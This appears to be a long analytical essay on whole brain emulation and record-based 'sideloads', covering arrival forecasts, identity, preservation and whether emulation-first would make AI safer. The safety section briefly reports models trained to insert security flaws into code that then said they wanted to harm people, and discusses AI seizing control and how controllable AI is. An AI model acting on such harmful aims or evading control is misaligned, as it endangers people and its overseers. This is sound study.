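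The history of mindfiles shows that records of a person can become more useful as models improve. Rothblatt's users filled their accounts for years, but the mindware needed to use their files did not exist. Given unchanged records from that period, a present-day language model can answer questions in the style of the person they describe. In 2024, Turchin was preparing files too long for the best models to read, because he expected the next year's models to be able to process them. In Park and colleagues' study, a fairly small open model reached 69.0% accuracy and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 72.8% using the same interviews and surveys.

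It also follows that a copy's skill is weak evidence of the original's. A sideload of a mediocre lawyer might draft excellent contracts, because the underlying model can. To make the copy realistic, its builder would have to limit its skill, and the Columbia twins' perfect knowledge suggests that this is difficult. An employer who wants good contracts would have no reason to add the lawyer's personality.

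Gwern sees a larger economic role for capture. *Guardian Angels* aims to make its user a hundred times more productive by giving a capable model the user's taste and judgement, so that it can do far more work without supervision. If that succeeds, personal records could become valuable to anyone directing many AI agents, and would influence what those agents do and for whom. But the general model would still do the extra work, and so far Gwern has found that even the best models write poor imitations of Gwern.

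A copy made from records still depends on a general model after it is made. The Replika app began partly as a chatbot of Roman Mazurenko, who had died, and Turchin reports that the company later disconnected the chatbot as the business moved towards AI girlfriends. Turchin put his own files on a public website so that anyone could run them on any model. Text files are easy to copy and keep, which gives such copies an advantage over preserved brains and company-owned chatbots.

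The two approaches could also work together. Turchin suggests that if technicians ever try to restore a damaged preserved brain, they could check its memories against a sideload. The original records would be safer to check against, since the sideload may have invented some of its answers.

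## Whether it would be safer to have emulation first

Because a sideload relies on a language model, it inherits whatever is unsafe about that model, whereas an emulation would get its motives from a human brain. This is why some people who worry about advanced AI have wanted emulation to come first, and have considered deliberately speeding it up. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* records a debate about one such plan, in which Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the AI-safety institute MIRI took part. Others think a serious attempt would make things worse, because the research would help someone build dangerous machines long before it produced an emulation.

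### Starting with a person

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, defends emulation first. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A faithful copy of a human already has human values, so nobody has to define them or train them in.
2. People can test the copy with methods they already use on humans.
3. The first emulations will be about as capable as humans, so they could not quickly seize control.
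4. Emulations can do safety research faster than biological humans.
5. Engineered AI will therefore be safer if emulations build it than if biological humans do.

The first premise dealt with what looked in 2017 like the hardest part of AI safety. Developers had to make an AI pursue the goals they chose, and state goals such as fairness precisely enough for a machine. They would need to do neither with an emulation of a fair-minded person. Eth points out that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to test for antisocial tendencies. As for control, the world already had seven billion minds of human ability, and none had taken over.

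Language models have made the first premise less important, because they learn a great deal about fairness from human writing without anyone defining it. Making a model act on that knowledge is still hard. After researchers trained models to slip security flaws into code, the models began to say they wanted to harm people, though the training presumably hadn't removed their knowledge that this is wrong. An emulation of a decent person would have that person's motives as well as the knowledge, if the copy was good enough.

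The fourth premise depends on how fast emulations can run. Eth uses Hanson's estimate that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than humans, so a team could do two thousand years of thinking in two years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the limit at about five times human speed. With 10,000 updates per simulated second, that speed leaves 20 microseconds for each update, and the arithmetic alone takes about 11. Ten times human speed would leave only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic.

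There would also be few emulations. djbinder estimates that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to about 40 million of Nvidia's H100s by the end of 2026, and that 1% of them could run 20 emulations. At five times human speed, those 20 could do about as much thinking as 100 people. That is enough for a research institute, but far short of the accelerated civilisation Eth had in mind.

Eth also suggests that emulations could help teach AI systems human values, because they could give more feedback than people in the same time. But when emulations are only five times as fast as people, a developer who wants more feedback can hire more people instead. A more speculative idea is to connect an AI directly to an emulated brain, so that the emulated person's wishes guide the AI much as emotions guide human reasoning. Engineers could make this connection more easily in software than through a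 skull.

### Are human motives safe enough?

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later set of notes from the same reading group, Bostrom doubts that human nature is a good template, since humans are often not very nice. He also thinks copying someone's values might take a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to work. The second point is more worrying, because a company could have an emulated lawyer who drafts excellent contracts without knowing whether the copy had kept the original's conscience.

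Eth expects the brain's tolerance of small disturbances to protect an emulation from small mistakes. djbinder thinks uploading might well produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane". Both could be right if, as djbinder argues, neuron firing is more robust than the rules by which synapses change. An emulation might then pass a psychiatric interview in its first week but fail one six months later because its synapses had changed in the wrong ways.

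djbinder also questions whether an emulation would be easier to trust than an AI. Researchers can already examine the internal states of language models, and by the time emulation works they will have spent far more effort on testing AI. They could record every neuron in an emulation too, which no psychiatrist can do with a patient, but they would still have to work out what the recordings meant. Humans have a long record of behaviour to judge from. None of it comes from people who have been copied, or who live at five times the speed of everyone they know.

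To keep up with engineered AI, emulations will probably have to make themselves more intelligent. Eth acknowledges that every modification could change their values, but expects them to avoid changes that would turn them into people they did not want to be. But the person who approves the tenth change has already been altered by the previous nine. If, for illustration, each change had a 99% chance of leaving someone's values intact, the chance that they were still intact after fifty changes would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. An unmodified copy could review each step, but it would have to judge the motives of someone much cleverer than itself.

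### Who would own them?

Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than average, because more people would want to upload someone better than themselves than would want to upload someone worse. That might happen if the public had a say in who was uploaded. But Eth concedes that unethical people could pay for their own uploading, and that once companies rented emulations as workers, the market would favor the most profitable ones. At djbinder's prices, only governments and very large companies could run emulations at first, so they would choose whom to upload.

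Choosing a good person to emulate might not be enough, either. An owner could erase an emulation that refused an order, restart it from a backup and ask again in a different way. Or the emulations themselves could gain power. A reader commenting on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay, argues that emulations able to increase their own intelligence would almost inevitably create a very unequal society. Emulations would be people, and powerful people have rarely treated the less powerful well.

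Controlling emulations closely could also mean mistreating them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI developers should avoid both creating AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration, and that these aims conflict. Emulation is an especially hard case because confining a program, testing it thousands of times and deleting the versions that fail, which are sensible precautions with ordinary software, may be terrible crimes if the program is a conscious copy of a person.

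These objections don't show that an emulation would be more dangerous than an engineered AI of similar ability. A copy of a kind and sensible person would still be an attractive starting point if it stayed accurate for years and answered to more than one owner. But djbinder gives only a 10% chance that copies of trusted people would provide a safety benefit that couldn't be achieved more cheaply another way. Biological humans with AI tools can do much of the supervision that such copies would do.

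### When partial knowledge helps the wrong project

Some critics would welcome a finished emulation but object to the research needed to make one. Bostrom ranks brain-inspired AI as less safe than both emulation and AI designed without much reference to the brain. According to Eth, this is because brain-inspired AI would be messier than a designed system, and so harder to align with chosen values, and would lack the compassion that comes with a real human brain.

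Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve. On this curve, an AI that has nothing in common with a brain is moderately safe. As the AI becomes more brain-like, its safety falls because the design gets messier, then climbs steeply as it approaches a full copy. The curve is based on judgement, not measurements. An emulation project that starts from little knowledge of the brain and stops partway could leave the world at the bottom of the curve.

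In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom expected a crude emulation with a "distorted human-ish mind" to come before an accurate one. He thought that before researchers achieved even the crude version, their efforts would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI".

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that an emulation needs nearly every part of the brain's workings to be right, while AI developers can use whichever partial results they find useful, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron or a method for copying a small piece of cortex. The essay concludes that solving everything about emulation would be very good, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad.

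Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an emulation requires ten separate discoveries about the brain, and researchers have an 80% chance of making each one within thirty years. The chance that they make all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, while the chance that they make at least five is over 99%. If any five are enough to build a powerful brain-inspired AI, someone will almost certainly be able to build it in that time, probably before anyone can finish an emulation. This calculation assumes that the discoveries are independent and that half of them would be useful without the rest, and nobody knows whether that is true.

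The essay adds that modellers are likely to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, as in Gwern's proposal to have neural networks stand in for brain regions. It is much easier to train a missing part to perform well than to make it work as the human part did. The result might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then drift as its inhuman learning rules took effect. AI companies could then develop this more capable but less human machine further.

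A secret project might keep partial results from AI companies, but according to the essay, it is implausible that so large an effort could avoid leaks for so long. The essay also argues that a project probably wouldn't succeed in copying a brain without learning anything useful about how brains work. To get a faithful copy, researchers would have to test models of neurons and small circuits along the way, and they would learn something from each test that an AI developer could use.

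### How much could AI still learn from the brain?

The spillover argument was stronger when progress in engineered AI seemed to have stalled. Language models have since reached their present ability with hardly any help from neuroscience. The essay accepts that few ideas have passed from brain research to AI so far, but attributes this to the limited progress of brain emulation. On that view, the past is a poor guide to what would happen if an emulation project came close to success.

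At least one company, the start-up Flourish, is trying to use neuroscience to develop AI. It raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The $500 million is more than ten times what the world spends on emulation in a year. Flourish hopes to build models that use much less power than language models, and one of its neuroscientists, quoted in the essay, wants to collect brain data to discover the brain's "core algorithm". The investment shows that companies would try to use partial knowledge of the brain, but not that they would succeed.

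An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which djbinder wrote mostly with Claude, tries to estimate the size of the effect. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million of emulation research would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days

so the research would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day, or by about four days on the highest assumptions. This is a sensible estimate for an average grant. It says less about a project that actually succeeds, which is what the essay fears, because one discovery about how the brain learns could matter more than hundreds of ordinary results.

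In the comments on the essay, a reader argues that leaks hardly matter now, since AI companies have no trouble improving their models without them. The essay's author replies that supporters of emulation expect an emulated person to become intelligent enough to protect humanity from AI. That would require the human brain to have some valuable ability that AI still lacks, and an emulation project would have to put that ability into a computer, where others could copy it. Without such an ability, the emulation could not do what its supporters want.

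The dilemma is a good reply to anyone who wants emulations for their intelligence, but a weaker one if the point is that people could trust them. An emulation no cleverer than existing AI might still be valuable for checking an AI's work, and building it would not have to give AI companies anything new. But then its only advantages over a biological human are that it is easy to copy and perhaps five times as fast, and it costs thousands of dollars for each hour of human work it does.

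Bostrom's ranking should also be reconsidered, because it compares brain-inspired AI with AI that people design deliberately and might therefore understand. Nobody designed the inner workings of language models that way, so today's leading AI already has much of the messiness that made brain-inspired AI look dangerous. Brain-inspired AI could still be worse, especially if it learned mainly from rewards and less from human writing. But the difference is probably smaller than Bostrom had reason to expect in 2014, which makes spillover less harmful.

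### Going through two transitions

Even if spillover never happened and emulation came first, Bostrom thinks engineered AI would probably follow. Engineered AI doesn't have to keep the structure of a human brain, so it could eventually become more powerful than any emulation. Humanity would then face the dangers of two transitions. If engineered AI came first, people might still develop emulation later, but emulations would add little danger because something more powerful would already exist.

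If the first transition has a probability *p*₁ of ending in catastrophe, and the second has a probability *p*₂ once the world has survived the first, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

which is close to *p*₁ + *p*₂ when both are small. All the percentages below are invented to show how the argument works.

| What comes first | Risk in the first transition | Risk in the second | Total risk |
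|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered AI | 20% | – | 20% |
| Emulation, which does not help with the second transition | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| Emulation, which halves the risk of the second | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Brain-inspired AI | 30% | – | 30% |

With these numbers, emulation is by far the safest first step when considered alone. But it adds a 5% risk of its own, so having it first increases the total risk unless emulations also reduce the risk of the second transition from 20% to below about 16%.

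*Superintelligence 27* lists several reasons from Bostrom's book to think it could be safer to have emulation first. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the arrival of engineered AI would be less of a shock. An AI should also be easier to control when the gap in ability between it and its controllers is smaller. And the group that led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without rivals close behind, although that lead could also give one group too much power.

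Eth adds that if a team of very capable emulations could not build a safe AI, biological humans would be even less likely to manage it. In his book, Hanson predicts that most emulations would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most humans today. He also predicts a much more competitive economy, and Eth admits that firms in a tight race might treat AI safety as a luxury.

Eth's comparison also leaves out what the other emulations would do. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make AI safe, raises this problem about biologically enhanced humans in the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. He expects smarter people to get better at both safety research and making AI more powerful, which would leave the world in a similar position. The same could easily be true of emulations. They would reduce the second risk only if more of them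 worked on safety than on building AI as fast as possible, or if they agreed to go slowly.

The invented numbers can also include spillover. Suppose a large effort to speed up emulation has a 10% chance of bringing emulation first, with the helpful result in the table, and a 20% chance of bringing brain-inspired AI first. Otherwise engineered AI arrives first, as it would have done anyway. The total risk is

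0.1 × 14.5% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.7 × 20% ≈ 21.5%

which is worse than the 20% from doing nothing. If the first two chances were the other way round, the total would be 19.9%, which is hardly any better than doing nothing. So on these numbers success would have to be about twice as likely as spillover before the effort was worth making.

Engineered AI is now so far ahead that both chances are probably much smaller. If they were 1% for emulation and 2% for brain-inspired AI, the effort would raise the total risk by only about 0.15 percentage points. Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense for people who expected it to arrive at about the same time as AI, and few people expect that now. Emulations can't help build the first superhuman AI if it already exists, so Eth's plan would now work only if AI development stopped long enough for emulation to catch up.

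### Which brain research to favour

Emulation requires several kinds of research, and some may help AI developers less than others. Eth proposes speeding up the development of nanoscale neural probes, which could record activity inside living synapses. Eth doubts that an emulation could work without them, because dead tissue shows structure but not activity, and a lot of the brain's processing happens inside cells. In Eth's view, a brain-inspired AI could probably do without the probes, because it needs only general principles of how the brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scans of dead tissue and laboratory experiments on neurons could be enough for emulation.

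Eth accepts that probes would also help brain-inspired AI to overtake other engineered AI, but argues that this matters less, because a speed-up changes which technology arrives first only if the two would otherwise arrive close together. Suppose that without probes, brain-inspired AI would arrive two years before emulation but twenty years after other engineered AI. If probes brought emulation forward by three years relative to brain-inspired AI, emulation would arrive a year before it. If they also brought brain-inspired AI forward by three years relative to other engineered AI, it would still be seventeen years behind.

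This is clever, but engineered AI comes first in the example regardless of the probes, and the situation today is similar. Probes could also have a drawback that Eth does not discuss. Recordings of living synapses would be some of the best evidence about how the brain learns, which developers of brain-inspired AI would want to know. A better reason to build probes may be that they could improve brain-computer interfaces. *Digital people could make AI safer* concedes that emulation seems a long way off, but suggests that such interfaces could arrive much sooner and help with alignment.

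Another proposal is to work on scanning brains but not on modelling neurons. A scan can be stored until somebody has a good enough neuron model, and until then it may be of little use to AI developers, whose artificial neurons behave quite differently from real ones. If scans of human brains already existed when someone discovered how neurons learn, emulation could follow soon, leaving less time for brain-inspired AI to get ahead. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, expects that researchers trying to emulate brains would learn enough to build a brain-like AI first, but thinks a radical advance in mapping brains before anyone understood them would at least be a start towards avoiding this.

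Scanning without modelling has its own problems. djbinder warns that a team might scan a human brain and discover later, when the brain no longer existed, that it had failed to record an important molecule. With a good neuron model, the team would have known what to record. Even without a neuron model, AI developers could use scans and recordings to train networks to imitate brain activity, much as they now train them to imitate text. Perhaps the proposal looks fairly safe because it leaves the hardest part of emulation, modelling neurons, to others.

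Byrnes now makes a more specific case for brain mapping that doesn't depend on emulation ever working. He divides the brain into two parts. The cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and understanding it would help people build powerful AI. The other part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons with different functions, and it produces innate drives such as those behind loneliness and compassion. If researchers knew how these groups make people care about each other, they might be able to give an AI similar motives.

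Byrnes says that scientists carefully study about ten of these groups each year, so three thousand would take three centuries at that pace. A connectome would show them which groups to study first. He thinks a connectome would add little to what AI developers could already learn about the cortex, because laboratories have published tens of thousands of papers on the cortex and the MICrONS data are public. A connectome also records the brain at a single moment, so it shows some of what an animal has learned but not how the animal learned it.

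The essay's author is not persuaded. A map of the whole brain includes the cortex, and someone could use it to build a rough model of a mouse's cortex, then enlarge the model and train it. The author also points out that many people have justified risky AI research by its benefits for safety, with mostly bad results. Byrnes replies that this is a reason to be sceptical of such arguments but not to reject them all. Their underlying disagreement is about strategy. The author mainly wants to delay advanced AI, while Byrnes doubts that anyone can delay it indefinitely and wants to understand as much as possible about human motives before it arrives.

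Byrnes has the better argument about the cortex, since a brain map would probably add little for companies that are already improving their models quickly without one. Time is a bigger problem for his plan, because he imagines a basic human connectome in about 2040 or 2050, followed by years of work to interpret it. But mice share some of the drives he wants to study, and the relevant parts of a mouse's brain are much smaller than a human brain. A project that mapped those parts first could produce something useful much sooner, and would reveal less about the cortex than a whole-brain map.

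## When emulation could arrive and what it could still change

The human connectome that Byrnes hopes for would be only one part of an emulation. Most forecasts put a complete human emulation in the second half of this century or later. Human-level AI will probably exist long before then. Emulation could still matter afterwards, mainly to people who hope to continue as uploads.

### How forecasters reach their dates

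*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) simulates the arrival of whole-brain emulation 100,000 times under different assumptions. Each run picks a level of detail for the emulation and a computing budget of between $1 million and $1 billion, then calculates when that budget will buy a fast enough computer. It also draws dates for a scanner that can handle a human brain and for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model. Emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates. The median across all runs was 2064.

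That median covers only the runs in which emulation arrived. In a fifth of all runs, computers never became fast enough. Sandberg also assumed that the neuroscience problem can be solved. The date depends heavily on how computing improves. Sandberg used a curve that eventually flattens. An older set of computing data moved the median to 2059, while steady exponential growth, which misses the faster progress after 2000, moved it to 2115.

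Computers were the last requirement to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's runs, and neuroscience was last in 35%. The $1 billion limit on hardware spending now looks too low, because AI companies spend far more. With a higher limit, computers would arrive earlier and neuroscience would usually be the last requirement. Sandberg had the least evidence about neuroscience, and warns that the inputs are "the author's own guesses".

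Neuroscientists expect a longer wait. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them in late 2024, some specialists in memory and the rest drawn from a conference on computational neuroscience. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. Respondents chose from a list of years that went from 2095 to 2125 to 2150, so the human figure could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137.

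Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others replied. The invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many replied out of enthusiasm for emulation. Neuroscientists may know best how much is missing, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly AI might change laboratory work.

Schons is more hopeful and suggests the late 2040s for human emulation on optimistic assumptions, but allows for an error of 20 to 50 years. The date depends on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, which Schons thinks is possible within three to eight years. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists contributed to the report Schons led, also says human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

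*When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) is a question on Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts. The median prediction among 173 forecasters was November 2073.

| Forecast | Early date | Median | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, if emulation ever arrives | 2053 (25% chance by then) | 2064 | 2080 (75%) |
| Metaculus | 2042 (low end of range) | 2073 | 2207 (high end) |
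| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2075 (10%) | 2125 | 2200 (90%) |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an emulation. The neuroscientists had to imagine one whose behaviour was indistinguishable from the original's. Schons's date is for a generic human brain, so an upload of a particular person would come even later.

### The chance that emulation comes first

A simple model turns these dates into odds. Suppose AI has the same chance of arriving every year until it does, and so does emulation. If *a* is the number of years until AI has an even chance of having arrived, and *e* is the same for emulation, the yearly chances are proportional to 1/*a* and 1/*e*. Emulation's chance of coming first is its share of the total:

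(1/*e*) / (1/*a* + 1/*e*) = *a* / (*a* + *e*)

Counting from 2026, a median of 2040 for AI gives *a* = 14, and Sandberg's date of 2064 for emulation gives *e* = 38. Emulation's chance of arriving first is then 14/52, or 27%.

2040 is a cautious estimate for AI. In mid-2026, the median forecast among about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters was that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030. Using 2030 instead of 2040 lowers the chance to 4/42, or about 10%.

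| Median date for emulation | AI median 2030 | AI median 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2064 | 10% | 27% |
| 2073 | 8% | 23% |
| 2125 | 4% | 12% |

All these figures are too high because they assume a constant yearly chance, and a human emulation could not arrive tomorrow the way an earthquake could. Nobody has the necessary scanner or a tested model of how human synapses change, and nobody has emulated even a worm. With a median of 2064, a constant yearly chance would give emulation about a 23% chance of arriving by 2040. Sandberg's model, in which emulation arrives only after all its requirements are met, gives 2.4%.

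A better calculation keeps the constant chance for AI but uses Sandberg's dates for emulation. It estimates the probability that AI will not have arrived by each date. Sandberg reports only a few points on the curve, so the results are rough. With an AI median of 2040, emulation's chance of coming first falls from 27% to about 17%. With a median of 2030, it falls from 10% to about 1%.

Even the 17% is too high. It comes mostly from futures in which AI is very late, since a constant yearly chance of AI arriving, with a median of 2040, leaves a 15% chance that it has not arrived by 2064. A world war or a long economic collapse could delay AI that much, but would probably delay emulation too. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that emulation never works.

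Forecasters who answer the question directly give estimates at the low end. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters put the chance that emulation is the first route to human-level digital intelligence at 1%. Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* requires the emulated human to be functioning, lasting and sane. The forecasters may well have used much the same reasoning as the calculation above, so their agreement with it adds only a little support.

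Experts in one survey gave emulation a better chance, but the question was about consciousness. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, what kind of computer system would first have subjective experience. The median probabilities were 50% for a machine-learning system, 15% for a brain simulation and 20% for no such system ever. A language model could do every human job without feeling anything, and an emulation arriving fifty years later might then still be the first conscious machine. So the 15% is compatible with a chance near 1% that emulation is first to reach human ability. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably has too many people who find digital minds plausible.

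### What a long pause would change

If governments stopped the development of advanced AI for long enough, emulation could catch up. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

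A ten-year pause in AI would still leave emulation unlikely to come first. Suppose AI could not arrive for ten years and then had the same prospects as it has now, with an even chance of arriving within four years. On Sandberg's dates, emulation's chance of coming first would rise from about 1% to about 6%. The pause would have to last until about 2060 to give emulation an even chance.

A real pause would affect emulation in other ways. A treaty that limited advanced chips would limit the computers an emulation needs, and one that banned brain-inspired AI might also restrict research on how neurons learn. But governments that gave up fast AI development might redirect some of its funding to emulation. A small fraction of AI's funding would transform the field, as the earlier comparison of budgets showed.

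It also matters how capable AI is when the pause begins. If AI had already reached human level, emulation could no longer be first, but it might still arrive before superintelligence. Researchers would then have very capable AI to help them throughout the pause, which Sandberg's model does not account for.

### What AI could speed up

Some of Caviola and Saad's participants pointed out that AI could make emulation arrive sooner. If it does, arrival dates based on today's pace of research are too late, and emulation might follow AI by years instead of decades.

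Software is already taking over the tracing of neurons, and completing that shift would remove most of the cost of proofreading. Better AI could also fit neuron models to recordings, choose the most informative experiments, and write simulators that spend less time passing messages between chips. A very capable AI might use a synapse's proteins to predict how its strength will change, a problem human researchers have barely begun to solve.

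Laboratory work is harder to speed up. Chemicals take time to soak into tissue, and gels take time to set and swell. A human brain would yield about 1.2 million cubic-millimetre blocks, each of which would need staining and imaging. More microscopes and robots would shorten the job, but building them would also take time. Human neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months to mature before anyone can test how their synapses change.

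Testing takes time as well. A team would want to scan and emulate at least one mouse before destroying a human brain, in case the scan missed something important. To check whether an emulated mouse learns over a year as real mice do, researchers would need a year of observations of real mice, which they could collect in advance. Even with no mistakes, working through two batches of cultured neurons, one mouse and one human brain would probably take most of a year.

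Suppose emulation needs 40 more years of work, of which 30 are analysis and programming and 10 are laboratory work that has to happen in order. If AI makes the first kind of work a hundred times faster and leaves the second alone, the total is

30/100 + 10 = 10.3 years

Making AI ten times faster again would save only about another three months. To save much more time, AI would have to shorten the laboratory work by running more experiments in parallel or replacing some with simulations.

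Schons expects AI to help greatly in some places but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the skill involved also comes from years of practice in the laboratory. This is a good argument about the next ten years. It is weaker against an AI that can run a laboratory itself and learn from thousands of experiments at once, though such an AI would still have to wait for cells to grow.

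will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, put the matter to forecasters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is about as capable as people at nearly all mental work. In late 2025 the 76 people who had answered put the chance at 1%. By mid-2026 there were 85 of them on Metaculus, and the figure was 4.5%. With so few forecasters, a handful of changed minds could account for the rise. Either figure implies that a delay of more than five years is very likely.

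If neuroscience is the last obstacle to be solved, emulations could become numerous quickly. In some of Sandberg's runs, computers were so cheap by then that $1 million would run billions of emulations. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take those cases, which require the brain to be simpler than expected. But a world that had already built enormous data centres for AI would be closer to them than the world was in 2014.

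### Keeping up with AI

Eon Systems, which created the virtual fly, wants uploading to let people keep pace with AI. As Hanson argued, an upload could benefit from faster computers as they appeared.

Uploads might help without fully keeping pace with AI systems. On the earlier estimate, an upload might think about five times as fast as a person. If AI systems did a year's worth of research in a week, an upload would have the equivalent of five weeks to understand it, while a biological scientist would have one. The extra time would be useful, but the upload would still fall further behind every week.

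An upload could copy itself and divide the reading among the copies, but they would have to explain what they had read to each other. To match a much more intelligent AI, the upload would have to alter its own mind, which would again put its values at risk. Hanson's hope that emulations would win back jobs from AI faces the same difficulty.

A more modest and realistic aim is for uploads to understand more than biological people do about a world that AI mostly runs. They would not age, and could wait for slow projects to finish. Whether they had any say in that world would depend more on laws and property than on how fast they thought.

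### Waiting in a preserved brain

For someone who expects to die before emulation works, the order of arrival matters less than whether a preserved brain keeps what an emulation would need. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked survey respondents to assume that an animal's brain had been fixed with chemicals and then stored at low temperature, that the procedure had worked perfectly, and that researchers knew how each type of cell in that species behaves. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could in theory use the brain to make an emulation with the animal's long-term memories.

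The figure rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the electrical behaviour of that animal's cells while it was alive. Nobody can make such recordings across a human brain, so the lower figure is the relevant one for people.

The median estimate was 41% on an easier question, whether a preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some memories. But the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so there seem to be two camps, and few people in either would put the chance at 41%. One of the survey's three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preservation, though it is hard to see how that would have produced the split.

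The optimists can point to surgery in which doctors cool patients until their brain activity stops. The patients keep their old memories, so those memories must be stored in something that survives without brain activity. About 70% of respondents thought this was mainly the pattern and strength of connections between neurons.

Many synapses sit on tiny bumps called spines, which can disappear when neurons are cold and reappear in the same places when the neurons warm up. Something other than the visible spine must therefore record its location, and a scan would have to capture that too.

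Reading a memory from a dead brain would be the most direct test. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories*, a group run by Kenneth Hayworth offers $100,000 to anyone who can identify one non-trivial memory from a static map of an animal's synapses. A mouse's route through a maze would be an example. Success would sway many doubters, though it would not show that an entire person could be recovered.

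Preserved brains also have to last until emulation arrives. Suppose technicians preserve a woman's brain in 2030, and the organisation storing it has a 1% chance of failing each year. If emulation arrives in 2125, her brain has a 38% chance (0.99⁹⁵) of still being in storage. Multiplying by the survey's 40% gives a combined chance of about 15%. If AI brought emulation forward to 2045, the chance of her brain lasting would rise to 86% and the combined chance to about 34%. The 1% is invented, and both combined figures assume perfect preservation and someone willing to pay for the revival. Still, she would gain a great deal from AI that came first and went well.

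The price could keep most people from being emulated. Metaculus forecasters, in the same group of questions that asked when emulation would arrive, gave a median estimate of $7,620 for an hour of the first human emulation's experience, with a range from $138 to $381,000. At the median, a year would cost about $67 million. If emulation arrives by 2100, the forecasters expected at most about 94,000 people to be uploaded in any five years, with a range from 649 to 17 million. By comparison, about 60 million people now die every year.

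### Would the upload be the same person?

Suppose the woman's brain does last, and in 2090 an upload wakes up, remembering her life and answering to her name. Some philosophers think a person survives as long as their memories, character and intentions continue, whatever physical system carries them. On this view she has survived, much like a patient whose brain activity stopped during surgery. Others think a person is a living body or a particular brain. The surgical patient wakes with the same brain, but the scan destroyed the woman's, so on their view the upload is a new person who knows a lot about her.

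Copying makes the first view harder to hold. Technicians could run the same scan on two computers, and both uploads would remember being her. They would be two different people, so they couldn't both be the woman who died. But if a single upload would have been her, it is strange that switching on a second computer in another building could mean she had not survived.

The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that strict identity matters less than people suppose. In his view, people have reason to care about whether someone in the future has their memories and carries on their plans, and both uploads do. Many people find this hard to accept about themselves, and few would agree to be killed even if they were told that a perfect copy of them already existed.

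Chalmers thinks the safest method would be to replace the brain a little at a time while the person stays conscious, since it is hard to name the step at which they would die. This would need devices that could take over from living neurons one by one, and nobody is close to making them. The method also couldn't help someone whose brain is already in storage.

No experiment on the upload could settle whether it is the same person as the original, because it would claim to be in either case. People would have to decide under uncertainty, and the sensible choice depends on what they stand to lose. Someone about to die gives up very little by having their brain preserved, even if they think the upload would probably be somebody else. A healthy forty-year-old would be risking several decades of ordinary life.

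### Settling for a copy made from records

Personality capture is available now, costs little and doesn't require anyone to die. Many people may find it good enough for comforting a family or keeping an expert's advice available without emulating the brain, even though the evidence that such copies can predict what someone would do in an unfamiliar situation is weak.

A sideload is a worse option than an upload for someone who hopes to go on living. If people are their bodies, neither would be them. If memory and character are what count, a sideload might carry on a small part of someone, but it would lack every memory they never recorded. The difference between the two therefore matters most to people who already believe that uploading could work.

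They may also doubt that a sideload would feel anything. Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median chance of 88% that a brain simulation could in principle be conscious, against 70% for machine-learning systems, which include sideloads. The second figure covers machine learning in general, including systems that nobody has designed yet, so a person might reasonably give a lower one for a chatbot that imitates them.

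Inexpensive imitations of people could take customers away from emulation. Someone who has spent years talking to a good imitation of a dead parent may see no reason to pay for a brain scan. Imitations could also increase demand for emulation, by getting people used to the idea of copying a person and then disappointing them. Neither effect would change the order in which AI and emulation arrive, but they could determine how much money goes into emulation once AI has made it feasible.

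Someone who plans ahead can keep both options open by leaving good records and arranging to have their brain preserved. A family that starts thinking about this after a death usually has only the records, because an unpreserved brain begins to break down within hours.
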